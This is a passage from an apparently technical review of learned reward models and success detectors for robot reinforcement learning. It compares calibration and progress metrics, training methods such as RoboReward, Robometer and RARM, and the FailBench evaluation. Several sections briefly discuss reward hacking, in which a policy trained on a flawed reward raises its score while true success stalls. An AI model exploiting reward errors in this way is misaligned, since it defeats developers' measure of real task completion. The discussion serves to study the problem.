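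Suppose 100 attempts have scores near 0.9 and 60 of them completed the task. The gap is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. If the model were calibrated, the completion rate in a group of 100 such attempts would have a standard deviation of only 0.03, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large. With 10 attempts, the standard deviation would be about 0.09, so small groups can show sizeable gaps by chance.

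The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of attempts in each bin:

| Score | Attempts | Completed | Gap |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.9 | 100 | 60 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 40 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 300 | 30 | 0.0 |

$$\text{ECE} = \frac{100 \times 0.3 + 100 \times 0.1 + 300 \times 0}{500} = 0.08.$$

The ECE of 0.08 is small because most attempts are clear failures with low, accurate scores, which bring down the average error. The error is largest for the highest scores, which training pushes the policy towards.

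A low ECE does not guarantee a useful score either. In the table, 130 of the 500 attempts completed the task, so a model that gave every attempt 0.26 would have an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5. A calibrated model can also give near-misses the same score as successes. If it gives 0.6 to 60 successes and 40 wrong-drawer attempts, that bin is perfectly calibrated.

The Brier score combines calibration with the ability to separate successes from failures. It is the average squared difference between the score $s_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a completed attempt and 0 for a failed one:

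$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i - y_i)^2.$$

A lower Brier score is better. The model in the table gets 0.17, and always predicting 0.26 gets 0.19. If the model's three scores were corrected to the true completion rates of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, its Brier score would fall to 0.15. So 0.02 of the 0.17 comes from poor calibration, and the remaining 0.15 from uncertainty that correcting the scores cannot remove. Like the other averages, the Brier score can hide a rare type of failure.

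Some calibration errors are harmless when a score is used as a reward. Halving every score from a calibrated model would greatly increase its expected calibration error (ECE), but versions of GRPO that divide by the standard deviation would compute the same advantages. Calibration still matters because if a score is calibrated on a policy's own attempts, the policy's average score equals its success rate. A policy that always narrowly fails could not then average 0.8 and beat one that succeeds half the time. However, it is difficult to keep the score calibrated for every policy that training might produce, as this would require.

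### Measures of progress

Many papers on robot reward models report measures that have little to do with completion. A common one is value-order correlation, introduced by Ma, Hejna and colleagues, which is the rank correlation between a model's progress scores for the frames of a successful video and the order of those frames. It ranges from −1 to 1. If five frames score, in order, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, only the second and third scores are out of order, and the correlation is 0.9.

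If scores are judged by how closely they follow the order of the frames, a model that simply raised its score with each frame would get a perfect 1. Vision-language models can behave much like this. When Ma, Hejna and colleagues showed Gemini 1.5 Pro frames in order, its scores tended to rise steadily whether or not the robot succeeded. They therefore shuffled the frames, keeping the first as a reference point, so that the model had to judge each frame by its content. Its scores for failed attempts then followed the true order much less consistently.

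Liu and colleagues tested a clock, a score that simply rises with time. They also played successful videos forwards and then backwards, so a good progress score should rise and then fall. The table compares the clock with three models. TOPReward uses the probability that a vision-language model assigns to the answer that the task is complete. The last column gives the percentage of success-failure pairs in which the success ends with the higher score.

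| Score | Value-order correlation (×100) | Forwards, then backwards (×100) | Success above failure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clock | 100.0 | 0.0 | 51.3% |
| TOPReward-32B | 93.6 | 25.3 | 59.8% |
| Robometer-4B | 86.1 | 89.4 | 81.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.5 | 96.2 | 90.4% |

The clock has a perfect value-order correlation but is no better than chance at recognising success. TOPReward has a higher correlation than Robometer but is much worse at recognising success.

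Value-order correlation can penalise a correct score. If a robot drops a cup halfway through a task and picks it up again, its true progress might be 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.3, 0.6 and 1. A model that reports exactly these values gets a correlation of only 0.71. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) therefore compares scores with targets that account for errors, rather than with time. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) still uses the correlation for clean successes and separately tests whether the final score predicts the outcome.

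Lee and colleagues use mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's rating and the correct rating on their scale from 1 to 5. Only a 5 counts as success, so the step from 4 to 5 matters far more than the others, but the measure weights every step equally. For example, suppose a test has five successes, correctly rated 5, and five near-misses, correctly rated 4. A model that rates everything 5 has an error of 0.5, even though it accepts every near-miss. A model that rates the successes 5 and the near-misses 2 has an error of 1.0, even though it separates the two groups perfectly.

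RoboReward-8B has an error of 0.665 on Lee and colleagues' benchmark, so its scores are usually within one level of the correct one. On FailBench, its balanced accuracy is 0.62, not far above chance. The two figures measure different things on different attempts, but the low error on the first benchmark did not carry over to reliable pass/fail verdicts on the second.

Some evidence favours mean absolute error. Lee and colleagues took versions of one reward model from different stages of its training, including the untrained original, and used each to train policies on three simulated tasks. Versions with lower error produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. However, a model that is still learning probably improves on most kinds of attempt at once. The experiment therefore does not show whether a finished model with many harmless errors is better than one with a few errors on near-misses.

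Best-of-$k$ selection is more closely tied to completion. A policy makes $k$ attempts at each task, the reward model picks the one with the highest score, and the result is the share of picks that succeeded. This is the right measure if developers want to use the model to pick attempts, but it leaves out too much for training. Only the top attempt counts, so a model that scores a success 0.52 and three failures 0.51 does as well as one that scores them 0.9 and 0.1. The scores also have no effect on the result when all $k$ attempts fail, which is when developers most want partial credit.

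Shum and colleagues found two reward models for code that improved selection almost equally, by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. The models differed by 0.095 in AUROC, which measures how well scores rank passing attempts above failing ones, and about threefold in expected calibration error (ECE). Training worked with the better-calibrated model and collapsed with the other. The better-calibrated model was also better at ranking, so it is unclear from this comparison whether calibration or ranking explains the difference in training.

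### Why calibration may not survive training

Whether a reward model is calibrated depends on the attempts it scores. Suppose a policy succeeds half the time, and 90 of every 100 attempts with scores near 0.9 are successes. A success is then nine times as likely as a failure to get such a score. If the same model scores a policy that succeeds 5% of the time, and successes and failures are each as likely as before to score near 0.9, the ratio of successes to failures among attempts with that score is $9 \times 5/95 \approx 0.47$. Only about 32% of them are successes, so a score of 0.9 is far too high for this policy.

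A reward model's calibration can vary with the agent it scores. For the SWE-Gym verifier, an earlier reward model for code, Shum and colleagues measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.164, 0.223 and 0.283 on three coding agents.

Training creates a similar shift, because it changes both the success rate and the mix of failures. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) analyses how this affects a reward model fitted to the initial policy's outputs. If the reward model is too simple to match the true reward everywhere, the best fit for those outputs is generally not the best fit for later ones. Even unlimited data from the initial policy does not solve this.

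In one illustration, a policy chooses points on a plane, the true reward has many peaks, and the reward model is a tiny neural network. The network ranked points well near the initial policy, but its accuracy fell quickly as the policy moved away, and the true reward rose at first and then fell. Retraining the network on the same kind of data, with more weight on points the current policy was likely to choose, brought the policy close to the best possible after three rounds. The method also helped language models write summaries, though in one comparison about two thirds of the gain came from a separate change that let the policy move further from its starting point.

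*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports a similar pattern in language models. Reward models that were accurate on other models' outputs but not on those of the policy being trained trained it poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the score rises while the true reward stalls or falls. Accuracy predicted a policy's improvement better when combined with the variance of the rewards, since a policy learns slowly from scores that are nearly all the same.

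*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2025) shows that, for learned rewards in general, a reward model with a low error on its data can still lead to a policy with high regret, meaning that the policy's true reward is far below the best policy's. For example, suppose a model scores 990 of 1,000 test attempts perfectly but gives 0.9 to the other ten, which are near-misses that should get 0. Its average error is only 0.009, but training could still favour a policy that always produces this kind of near-miss and never succeeds.

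An average error can rule this out only if it is small compared with the share of such near-misses in the test set. If the test set contains no near-misses, even an error of zero would not rule it out.

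## How do robot reward models learn success and progress?

Most robot reward models are vision-language models trained further on videos of earlier attempts. They differ mainly in how the videos are labeled. A label can be a judgment of success or failure, a number for how far the task has progressed, or a comparison between two moments or two attempts.

### From verdicts to time labels

Engineers used to build a separate success detector for each setting. Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) note in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* that these detectors were often accurate only for the tasks and conditions in their training data. They instead treated success detection as question answering. Their model receives a short video and a question such as "Did the robot successfully insert a medium gear?", and answers yes or no.

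Human raters labeled each attempt by marking the first frame in which the task was complete. If they disagreed, the majority decided whether the attempt had succeeded, and the median of the marked frames became the moment of success. Software then cut the video into clips of about seven seconds. The correct answer for a clip was "yes" if the clip ended after the moment of success, unless the robot had undone the task by then, for example by pulling the gear out again.

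Du and colleagues used these clips to fine-tune Flamingo, an early vision-language model. They counted a whole robot attempt as a success only if the model output "no" for the first clip and "yes" for the last. Their detector worked better with new instructions and changed scenes than detectors designed for each domain, but first-person videos of everyday human activities remained difficult.

A progress score needs more than this, because every moment of the video has to have a number. People can supply the numbers, but Zhang and colleagues note in their survey that this is costly and subjective. The usual shortcut is to use the clock. If a successful demonstration lasts $T$ steps, the label at step $t$ is

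$$p_t = \frac{t}{T},$$

so the halfway point gets 0.5 and the last frame gets 1. Nobody has to watch the video.

This label treats every second as equal progress, but careful alignment can take a long time with little visible change, and a single movement can complete a major step. This uneven pace makes the progress values inaccurate but leaves the frames in the right order. Stalls, drops and retries cause worse errors because a later frame may show the same progress as an earlier one, or less. Suppose a robot takes 20 seconds to put a cup on a shelf, but drops the cup at 8 seconds and picks it up again at 14. The label is 0.40 just before the drop and 0.50 two seconds later, while the cup is lying on the table. If a policy's reward is the change in a score that follows these labels, the policy earns 0.10 over those two seconds even though it dropped the cup.

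For failed attempts the formula breaks down completely, since it would give the last frame of every failure a label of 1.

*Beyond Monotonic Progress* measured how much this matters on four real-robot tasks. Some of the test videos contained mistakes that the human operator then corrected. A good reward model should give a higher score before the mistake than around the start of the correction. Robometer, which learns partly from time labels, did so in 8.6% of cases. Random scores would be right about half the time, and scores that simply rose with time would never be right, because the state before the mistake always comes earlier. Yet on successful attempts without mistakes, Robometer had the highest value-order correlation of the four models tested, at 0.994.

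### RoboReward: turning successes into failures

RoboReward, which Lee and colleagues released in January 2026, avoids time labels by scoring each attempt at its end on the 1-to-5 scale described earlier. A 5 means success, a 4 means the attempt missed one minor requirement, a 3 means it made good progress but violated a major requirement or several requirements, a 2 means it made a small but insufficient change, and a 1 means it made no change relevant to the goal.

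The main difficulty was a shortage of failed attempts. Most of the videos came from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million demonstrations on 22 types of robot. Lee and colleagues treated all of these as successes and scored each one 5. A model trained on them alone could fit its data perfectly by always predicting 5.

They created failures from the same videos in two ways. One was to keep the video and change the instruction. A vision-language model described the video in detail, and a language model then proposed other instructions that the robot would have carried out only partly or not at all. For example, suppose the robot puts a pepper in a pot on the stove. If the new instruction is to put the pepper on the shelf, the video shows partial progress, because the robot moved the pepper. If the new instruction is to clean the pot, the video shows no progress.

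The other method kept the instruction and cut the video short at an early, middle or late point. In both cases, a vision-language model checked whether the score matched the rubric, and the pipeline discarded examples that failed.

Lee and colleagues also added real failures from RoboArena, a project where people evaluate robot policies by scoring each attempt from 0 to 100. The final training set had 45,072 examples. The test set had another 2,831, and people confirmed every label in it. No task description appeared in both sets. Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned two sizes of the vision-language model Qwen3-VL to predict the score from the video and the instruction.

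RoboReward-8B, the larger model, had the lowest error of 22 models on this test, at 0.665. GPT-5 mini was close behind at 0.691, and the original Qwen3-VL-8B had an error of 0.892. These figures are averages, and errors varied widely between data sets. On one two-armed robot, RoboReward-8B was off by about 1.4 levels.

The next table shows how much the artificial failures helped the smaller model. The figures are mean absolute errors, so lower is better.

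| Training data for the 4B model | Whole test | RoboArena only |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (original Qwen3-VL-4B) | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without any artificial failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Training without artificial failures made the model worse than it was at the start, probably because it learned to give every video in the style of Open X-Embodiment a 5.

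But the artificial failures made no difference on RoboArena, where the failures are real. Most of the benefit therefore appears on test examples that the same pipeline produced. This is hard to see in the overall figure because it gives each source data set roughly equal weight. RoboArena supplies over a third of the test examples but counts for only about 5% of the average.

This result makes sense because the robot in the artificial failures still moves as it does in a successful demonstration. A video paired with a changed instruction looks like the right action on the wrong object, and a video cut off near the end looks like an attempt that stops just short. The videos rarely show common failures of a policy in training, such as a gripper missing the object or a peg jamming at an angle.

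### Why Lee and colleagues chose a progress score

Lee and colleagues chose the five-level score after an experiment on three simulated tasks. They fine-tuned one vision-language model to predict the binary outcome, another to predict progress from 0 to 1, and a third to predict progress in five levels. Each model then supplied the reward for training a policy with DSRL. This algorithm leaves a pretrained policy unchanged and learns which random noise to feed into it, since different noise produces different movements.

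Policies learned much faster from either progress score than from the learned binary reward, and nearly as fast as from the simulator's true binary reward.

The true binary reward worked at least as well as the progress scores, so this isn't evidence that partial credit is better than a binary reward in general. The learned imitation of the binary reward worked badly. Lee and colleagues conclude that a useful progress reward is easier to learn than a success reward. One possible reason is that a progress score does little harm when it is off by one level, while a wrong verdict turns a success into a complete failure or the reverse.

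Two features of the experiment probably favoured the progress scores. The scores' labels came from the simulator's measure of progress, which should be more accurate than elapsed time. The policy had also learned from demonstrations first, so it didn't have to discover the task from scratch. The 0.83 correlation described earlier comes from the same three tasks.

### Robometer: learning from failures without scores

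*Robometer*, released in March 2026, keeps the time labels but adds a way to use failed attempts that nobody has scored. Its training set has more than a million videos from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people and simulations, and by design it includes many failed attempts.

During training, the model receives two videos of eight frames each. Both have the same number of frames so that the model can't use length as a clue to quality. Three small output networks, called heads, make separate predictions:

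- The progress head scores each frame of the first video. For successful demonstrations, its target is $t/T$.
- The success head estimates whether the task is complete at each frame. Its target is 1 for the last frame of a demonstration and 0 for all earlier ones.
- The comparison head predicts which of the two videos carries out the instruction better.

Some operators keep recording after they have finished, so frames that show a completed task would get a success label of 0. The developers therefore watched ten videos from each source to find out when the task ended.

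The comparison head lets the model learn from unscored failures. In the simplest case, the developers pair a successful demonstration with a failed attempt at the same task. The failure needs no progress label, because the model only has to learn which of the two is better.

Other pairs show two different tasks. The training program picks one of the two instructions at random, and the video of the other task is labeled the worse of the two. Its progress target is 0 for every frame, however well the robot performed. The remaining pairs use rewound videos. For example, a cup moves towards the shelf and then back along the same path, and the progress targets fall while the video runs backwards.

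All three heads share one underlying network, so training on comparisons can also improve the progress scores. The developers tested this on 976 videos from scenes outside the training data. In the table, "correct order" is Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that the final score ranks correctly minus the share it ranks incorrectly. The last column is the average difference in final score between successful and failed attempts.

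| Training | Value-order correlation | Correct order | Success minus failure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Plus comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Plus failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

With training on progress labels alone, the final score for a successful attempt was on average only 0.08 higher than for a failed one. Adding comparisons tripled this gap even before any failed attempts were included in the training data, and including them widened it further. The value-order correlation hardly changed.

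The three versions ranked in the same order when used to train policies on two simulated tasks. Policies trained with the full version needed a quarter to half as many attempts as those trained with a binary reward.

More varied data also helped. Robometer had a tau of 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data, compared with 0.50 for RoboReward-4B. Training on its own data set raised Robometer's tau to 0.64.

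The pairs with different tasks should teach the model to give no credit for the wrong action, but they don't seem to be enough. Luo and colleagues found that Robometer barely separated successes from attempts that opened the wrong drawer. A likely reason is that two randomly chosen videos differ in many ways, such as the room, robot and objects. The model can then match a video to the instruction without learning to check which of several drawers the robot opened.

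### Labelling the moment when something goes wrong

Rewound videos of successes show progress being undone, but only by retracing the original path. A dropped cup, for example, falls instead of retracing its path. Several projects have therefore tried to get training signals from real mistakes.

For Event2Reward, Nie and colleagues marked events such as stalls, drops and recoveries in about 100,000 recordings of real robots. GPT-5.6 Sol annotated each recording in two passes, and people annotated it independently. On the RoboArena recordings, the model and the people agreed on the main type of event 88% of the time, and a third person reviewed disagreements.

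The annotators didn't have to put a number on progress. They marked which moments to compare, and the training objective penalises the model if it gets the comparison wrong. For a drop followed by a recovery, the penalty at time $t$ is

$$\big[\,p_t - \min(p_{\text{before}},\, p_{\text{recovered}}) + m\,\big]_+^2,$$

where $p_t$ is the score while the cup is lost, $m$ is a safety margin, and the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. Suppose the score is 0.60 before the drop and 0.55 after the recovery, with a margin of 0.10. Any score above 0.45 while the cup is on the table then incurs a penalty. Nobody has to decide whether the cup on the table is worth 0.2 or 0.3.

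Clean successes still have time labels, which are necessary for a usable reward. Nie and colleagues trained one version on comparisons alone. It put more moments in the right order than the others, but its scores varied by only 0.002 within an attempt on average, too little to be useful as a reward. The scores of the version trained on both varied by 0.51. On unseen recordings of drops without recovery, they fell as they should in 54% of the comparisons, against 42% with time labels alone.

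Nie and colleagues also tested whether comparing whole attempts, as Robometer does, would work as well as making comparisons within attempts. On four simulated tasks, the success rate averaged over training was 19.6% with time labels only, 19.4% with whole-attempt comparisons added, and 36.7% with comparisons within attempts. This makes sense because the policy is rewarded for changes in the score, and comparing whole attempts doesn't show when the worse one went wrong.

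Nie and colleagues add their reward model's score to the true binary reward as a potential, which they set to zero in terminal states. They compared this model with Robometer on three real insertion tasks, first adapting both models to each task with five successful and five flawed attempts. After 30 minutes of training, policies succeeded 60.0% of the time with Nie and colleagues' model, 37.8% with Robometer and 23.3% with the binary reward alone. Each result averages three training runs per task.

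The method in *Beyond Monotonic Progress* needs even less annotation. Operators often make a mistake while demonstrating a task and try again, and the annotator marks only the moment when the correction starts. The model learns to give lower scores around that moment than shortly before or after it. Comparisons further from the marked moment count for less, because the mistake is less certain to have affected them.

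The developers annotated 30 attempts per task. The resulting model scored the state before the mistake above the retry in 74% of cases, compared with 8.6% for Robometer and about 30% for a model they trained to predict the number of steps left until success. They also tried drawing a dip into the time labels by hand, but this reached only 49%.

The scores were used for imitation rather than reinforcement learning. The policy was trained on a mixed set of demonstrations, with less weight on stretches where the score rose little or fell. It succeeded in 80% of attempts across four tasks, compared with 41% for ordinary imitation and 63% with the model that predicts remaining steps. Each task had 20 test attempts. It is still unknown whether the scores would be reliable enough for reinforcement learning, where a policy can learn movements that receive high scores by mistake.

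### Comparing an attempt with a success

Another approach needs no examples of failure. The reward model learns what success looks like and gives less reward when an attempt differs from it.

*RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a single successful demonstration of each task. Its model compares short video clips and was trained on ordinary videos, without robot data. In training, two clips from the same stretch of a video count as similar. Clips from elsewhere, or from the same stretch played backwards, count as different. This teaches the model to distinguish clips by direction of movement as well as appearance.

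During policy training, the model compares the last few frames with every part of the demonstration and finds the best match. If that match is 60% of the way through, the estimated progress is 0.6. A confidence gate accepts the estimate only if the match exceeds a threshold, which is set for each part of the demonstration based on how well the demonstration matches itself. The policy receives a reward of 1 if the estimate passes the gate and is higher than before. Otherwise, the estimate stays where it was and the reward is 0.

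The score never falls, so a robot that drops the cloth stops gaining reward but keeps what it already has. It can't collect the same reward twice by undoing and repeating its progress. But a failed attempt that gets far still receives more reward than one that fails early, so the guarantee for potential-based shaping doesn't apply.

RARM helped most on folding a piece of clothing with two arms. The original policy succeeded in 2 of 30 attempts. After 90 training attempts, it succeeded in 25 of 30 with RARM, 9 with Robometer and 7 with the binary reward. The binary reward gave the policy almost nothing to learn from, because the policy rarely completed all three stages of the fold by chance. After 30 training attempts, the policy trained with RARM still succeeded in only 4 of 30, so RARM also needed some partial folds to build on.

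Yang and colleagues illustrate the effect of the gate with one successful and one failed fold. With the gate, the failed attempt collected half as much reward as the successful one. Without it, the failed attempt collected almost twice as much. Half is still a lot of reward for a failed attempt, and one pair of videos can't show how typical this result is.

Dream2Reward looks at movement instead of position. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Dream2Reward*, trained a model on successful robot and human videos to predict how the scene should change over the next half-second. It makes this prediction in an internal representation of the image, where a change has a direction and a size. The reward depends on how well the actual change agrees with the prediction in both respects:

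$$s = \cos\theta \cdot \exp\!\left(-\left|\log\frac{\text{actual size}}{\text{predicted size}}\right|\right).$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the two changes. The final reward also subtracts $0.3 \times (1 - \text{the second factor})$. A movement in the right direction but half the expected size has a second factor of 0.5, so it gets $0.5 - 0.15 = 0.35$. A stuck robot gets about −0.3, and a movement of the right size in the opposite direction gets −1. The reward can drop as soon as something slips, even if the scene still looks nearly finished.

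On 400 recordings from a real robot, the average reward separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.93 for Robometer. The mix of recordings made this test easier, because all 166 failures came from a trained policy, while 200 of the 234 successes were human demonstrations. A model could therefore do well partly by recognising the smoother movements of a human operator.

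The policy results are also close. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues used each reward model to label a fixed set of recordings, then used the labels to improve a policy. Across four tasks, the policy succeeded in 69 of 200 attempts with Dream2Reward and 56 of 200 with Robometer, up from 34 with imitation alone. Chance could plausibly explain the 13-success gap between the two reward models, although Dream2Reward was ahead on all four tasks.

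### Staging failures in simulation

In *DenseReward*, Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026) criticise RoboReward and Robometer for reusing existing videos, which leaves out events such as missed grasps, collisions and drops. They stage these events in a simulator instead. Their software divides each task into reaching, grasping, lifting, moving and placing, then interferes at a chosen stage. It shifts the grasp target so that the gripper misses the object, turns off collision avoidance, or twists the arm during transport so that the object falls.

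The software can label every frame because it has the time of each failure. The target score rises until the collision, missed grasp or drop, then declines, and rises again if the robot recovers. Automatic checks discard attempts where the interference doesn't work, for example when the gripper catches the object anyway. The simulator produced about 12,500 attempts, and other collections brought the total to 26,579.

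The trained model's average error was 0.081 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error was 0.131 when the training data had no failures, and RoboReward-8B's was 0.230. However, the test labels follow the same conventions as the training labels, which puts other models at a disadvantage. One convention gives an attempt with shaky movements a lower score even if it succeeds, which is questionable for a pass-or-fail task. The trained model's error was also much higher on real-robot videos, at 0.259.

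Fang and colleagues then trained policies on a real robot. Their baseline subtracts 1 for every short sequence of movements until the task is complete, and their version also adds the model's score. Success rose from 6 to 8 attempts out of 10 at stacking cups and from 4 to 7 out of 10 at putting a ball in a basket, but ten attempts per task are too few to be sure of the size of the gain. The reward depends on the level of the score, not on its change, so the robot is penalized only slightly for waiting close to the goal. A robot that waits in a near-miss with a score of 0.9 loses 0.1 per sequence, while one that is still at 0.2 loses 0.8. Completing the task is still better than waiting.

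All these models rely on camera images, and most use only a few frames at a time. Zhang and colleagues write in their survey that current progress models may miss changes such as precise alignment, slight object motion and unstable grasps, and they suggest adding force and touch sensors. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in RARM.

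## How well do models recognise a completed task from images?

Researchers test a success detector without training a policy by running it on recordings of finished attempts and comparing its outputs with the known outcomes. None of the recorded failures come from a policy that has learned to exploit the detector's errors, so the error rate could be higher during training.

### A test on fourteen robot data sets

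FailBench, released in September 2026 by Navasardyan and colleagues, contains 2,197 attempts from 14 public data sets, 12 recorded on real robots and 2 in simulation. Of these attempts, 1,176 failed. About three quarters of the failures happened naturally, while a trained policy or a human operator was trying to do the task. People produced most of the rest by making mistakes on purpose or editing successful recordings. The labels come from the original data sets. Navasardyan and colleagues checked about a quarter of the attempts by hand and replaced those that had wrong or ambiguous labels.

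The test covered 13 models: six general-purpose vision-language models, two trained for robot work in general and five specialised in judging robot attempts. Each model received the instruction and the recording and judged whether the attempt had succeeded. The table gives the balanced accuracy of five of the models; guessing would score 0.50. The mean covers 13 of the 14 data sets, because the other contains only failures. In RoboFAC, people staged mistakes such as putting an object down in the wrong position. RoboArena contains ordinary attempts by trained policies. In REASSEMBLE, an operator uses a robot arm to fit parts onto a standard task board and remove them.

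| Model | Mean | RoboFAC | RoboArena | REASSEMBLE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Guardian | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

At the best mean, 0.77, roughly one verdict in four is wrong. Newer models may do better. GPT-6.1 Sol did well in Liu and colleagues' ranking test, although ranking two attempts doesn't require deciding whether either one succeeded.

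### Visible motion and hidden contact

Navasardyan and colleagues attribute the differences between data sets to the kind of evidence needed to judge whether a task succeeded. Models do very well when they can judge the outcome from how an object moved, but they are close to chance when it depends on physical contact, such as whether a part is seated or the gripper has closed on it. No model scored above 0.60 on REASSEMBLE, and the average was 0.52. In a shot of the whole workspace, a seated peg and an unseated one may differ by only a few dozen pixels.

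This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is fairly loose. Nobody labeled the attempts by the kind of evidence they required. Navasardyan and colleagues suggest that REASSEMBLE may also be hard because judging it takes knowledge of that particular board. They informally inspected a small share of the errors and found that models usually detected when the robot handled the wrong object, but often missed a slipped grasp or an object released in the wrong place. A misplaced object is visible, so the distinction between motion and contact isn't clear-cut. Specialised reward models may also differ from general-purpose ones here, since Robometer had trouble with wrong-drawer attempts.

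If only a small part of the image shows whether the task succeeded, cropping to that part should help. Navasardyan and colleagues had one model look at four frames and the instruction and draw a box around the relevant region. A second model then judged the cropped recording. With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, mean balanced accuracy rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. The gain was nearly 11 points on one simulated data set but only 2.3 on REASSEMBLE.

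The benefit seems to come from removing distractions. With Gemma as the judge, blacking out everything outside the box worked almost as well as cropping (0.784 against 0.787), and enlarging the crop to the original frame size worked less well (0.774). The gain is small, since Gemma's mean on uncropped recordings was 0.77 in this experiment. That mean was 0.75 in the main test, probably because the settings for generating its answers were different.

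FailBench leaves out many borderline attempts. It counts attempts in the RoboReward data rated 5 as successes and those rated 2 or 3 as failures, but drops those rated 4, which missed one minor requirement. It also drops attempts that two other data sets label "suboptimal" or "partial progress". This makes the labels more reliable, but models are probably less accurate on near-misses than the table suggests.

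### Giving the robot the benefit of the doubt

Gemma writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict, so Navasardyan and colleagues could look for the causes of its errors. They found that it tended to default to success when the evidence was ambiguous. In one recording, a toy lay at the mouth of a drawer. Gemma's reasoning included the question of whether the toy was inside but no answer, and Gemma still classified the attempt as a success. In another recording, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl. The bowl was empty in every later frame, but Gemma's reasoning described the apple as clearly visible inside it.

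Multiple camera views did not always help. In one case, Gemma classified an attempt as a success even though two of its three views showed the grapes still on the table. In the third, the grapes seemed to be between the gripper's jaws.

These examples come from one model, and not every detector has the same bias. RoboFAC-7B, a specialised detector, rejected all 30 failures in the RoboFAC sample but also 28 of the 30 successes.

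Gemma's wrong answers had longer reasoning than its right ones, averaging 1,868 characters against 1,464. Navasardyan and colleagues conclude that more reasoning does not remove the bias. But they did not vary the amount of reasoning for the same cases, and harder cases may prompt longer reasoning. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) did vary it, with judges of agents that operate computers. More reasoning improved the weakest judges' accuracy by a few points and barely improved the strongest judges' accuracy.

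Combining judges also helps little. A majority vote of the three best FailBench models scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best model alone. On contact-rich assembly, the vote scored only 0.55. Sun and colleagues gained about one point from a similar vote.

### Why the developers' own results look better

All five specialised detectors scored below the general-purpose models they were fine-tuned from. RoboReward-8B had a mean score of 0.62, compared with 0.68 for the original Qwen3-VL-8B. The difference was negligible for Guardian and one other detector.

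Unfamiliar data explain part of this. On two data sets from Guardian's own developers, it scored 0.74 and 0.85, compared with 0.58 and 0.56 for its base model. On the other eleven, it scored 0.60 and the base model 0.64. The benefit of Guardian's training did not carry over to other robots and scenes.

Some published accuracy figures are less impressive than they look. RoboFAC-7B had a reported accuracy of 80.6% on a test set in which 79.7% of the attempts were failures, so always answering "failure" would have scored only 0.9 percentage points lower.

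RoboReward-8B's developers trained it to grade attempts, and on their benchmark it graded more accurately than the original model. But when Navasardyan and colleagues tested pass-or-fail verdicts on 100 recordings from the same benchmark, both models scored 0.71.

Artificial failures may also inflate a detector's score. If developers create failures by editing successful recordings, a detector can learn to recognise traces of the editing. FailBench doesn't isolate this effect, but its results suggest that the visibility of a failure can matter more than its origin. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.89 on a data set of natural failures, most of which were timeouts, and only 0.67 on one where people had staged mistakes in kitchen tasks.

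FailBench gives models only images, although four of its data sets also include recordings of force or sound. Its robots are all tabletop arms with two-fingered grippers. Its labels are binary, so the results don't measure how well a model estimates progress.

### The case for collecting robot failures

*Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, June 2026) argues that robot reward models are too optimistic because they were trained on too few real failures. Language-model developers can easily generate bad answers, but bad robot behaviour takes time to record and can damage equipment, and researchers who train robots by imitation usually discard recordings of it. The paper calls on companies and laboratories to release the failure data they already record.

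One study tested three reward models on RoboArena recordings by adding up each model's scores over an attempt and comparing the resulting rankings with those of human evaluators. The models agreed with the evaluators on 72–77% of pairs of attempts at picking and placing objects, but only 52–62% for using tools. In one recording, a robot pouring nuts onto a plate spilled some beside it, and two of the models kept raising their scores.

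Adding up scores is a questionable way to judge completion, since an attempt that reaches 0.8 early and stays there can get a higher total than one that finishes late. The human ranking reflects safety and quality as well as success. The results are therefore evidence of disagreement with the human ranking but don't give a false positive rate.

In a second experiment, Tian and colleagues gave a GPT-5-based reward model examples of failure before it scored new attempts. Written descriptions barely helped. Adding images of real failures improved ranking accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks. For pouring and tool use, the model also needed examples of how its scores should fall during a failure, which brought an improvement of about 10%. The examples came from the same tasks as the test attempts, so a general-purpose reward model might improve less on new tasks.

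One objection is that the models lack information from sensors such as touch and force. Tian and colleagues reply that people can judge these attempts without it. That is convincing for spilled nuts, but less so for insertion, where a badly seated part can look identical to a properly seated one. Another objection is that developers could instead teach models to report their uncertainty. The reply to this is stronger: without examples of failure, there is no good way to measure how often a model accepts a failed attempt.

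On FailBench, Guardian, ViFailback and RoboFAC did worse on average than their base models, even though all three were built around examples of failure. More examples of failure will probably help only if they cover many robots and scenes and resemble the mistakes policies actually make.

### When the screen looks finished

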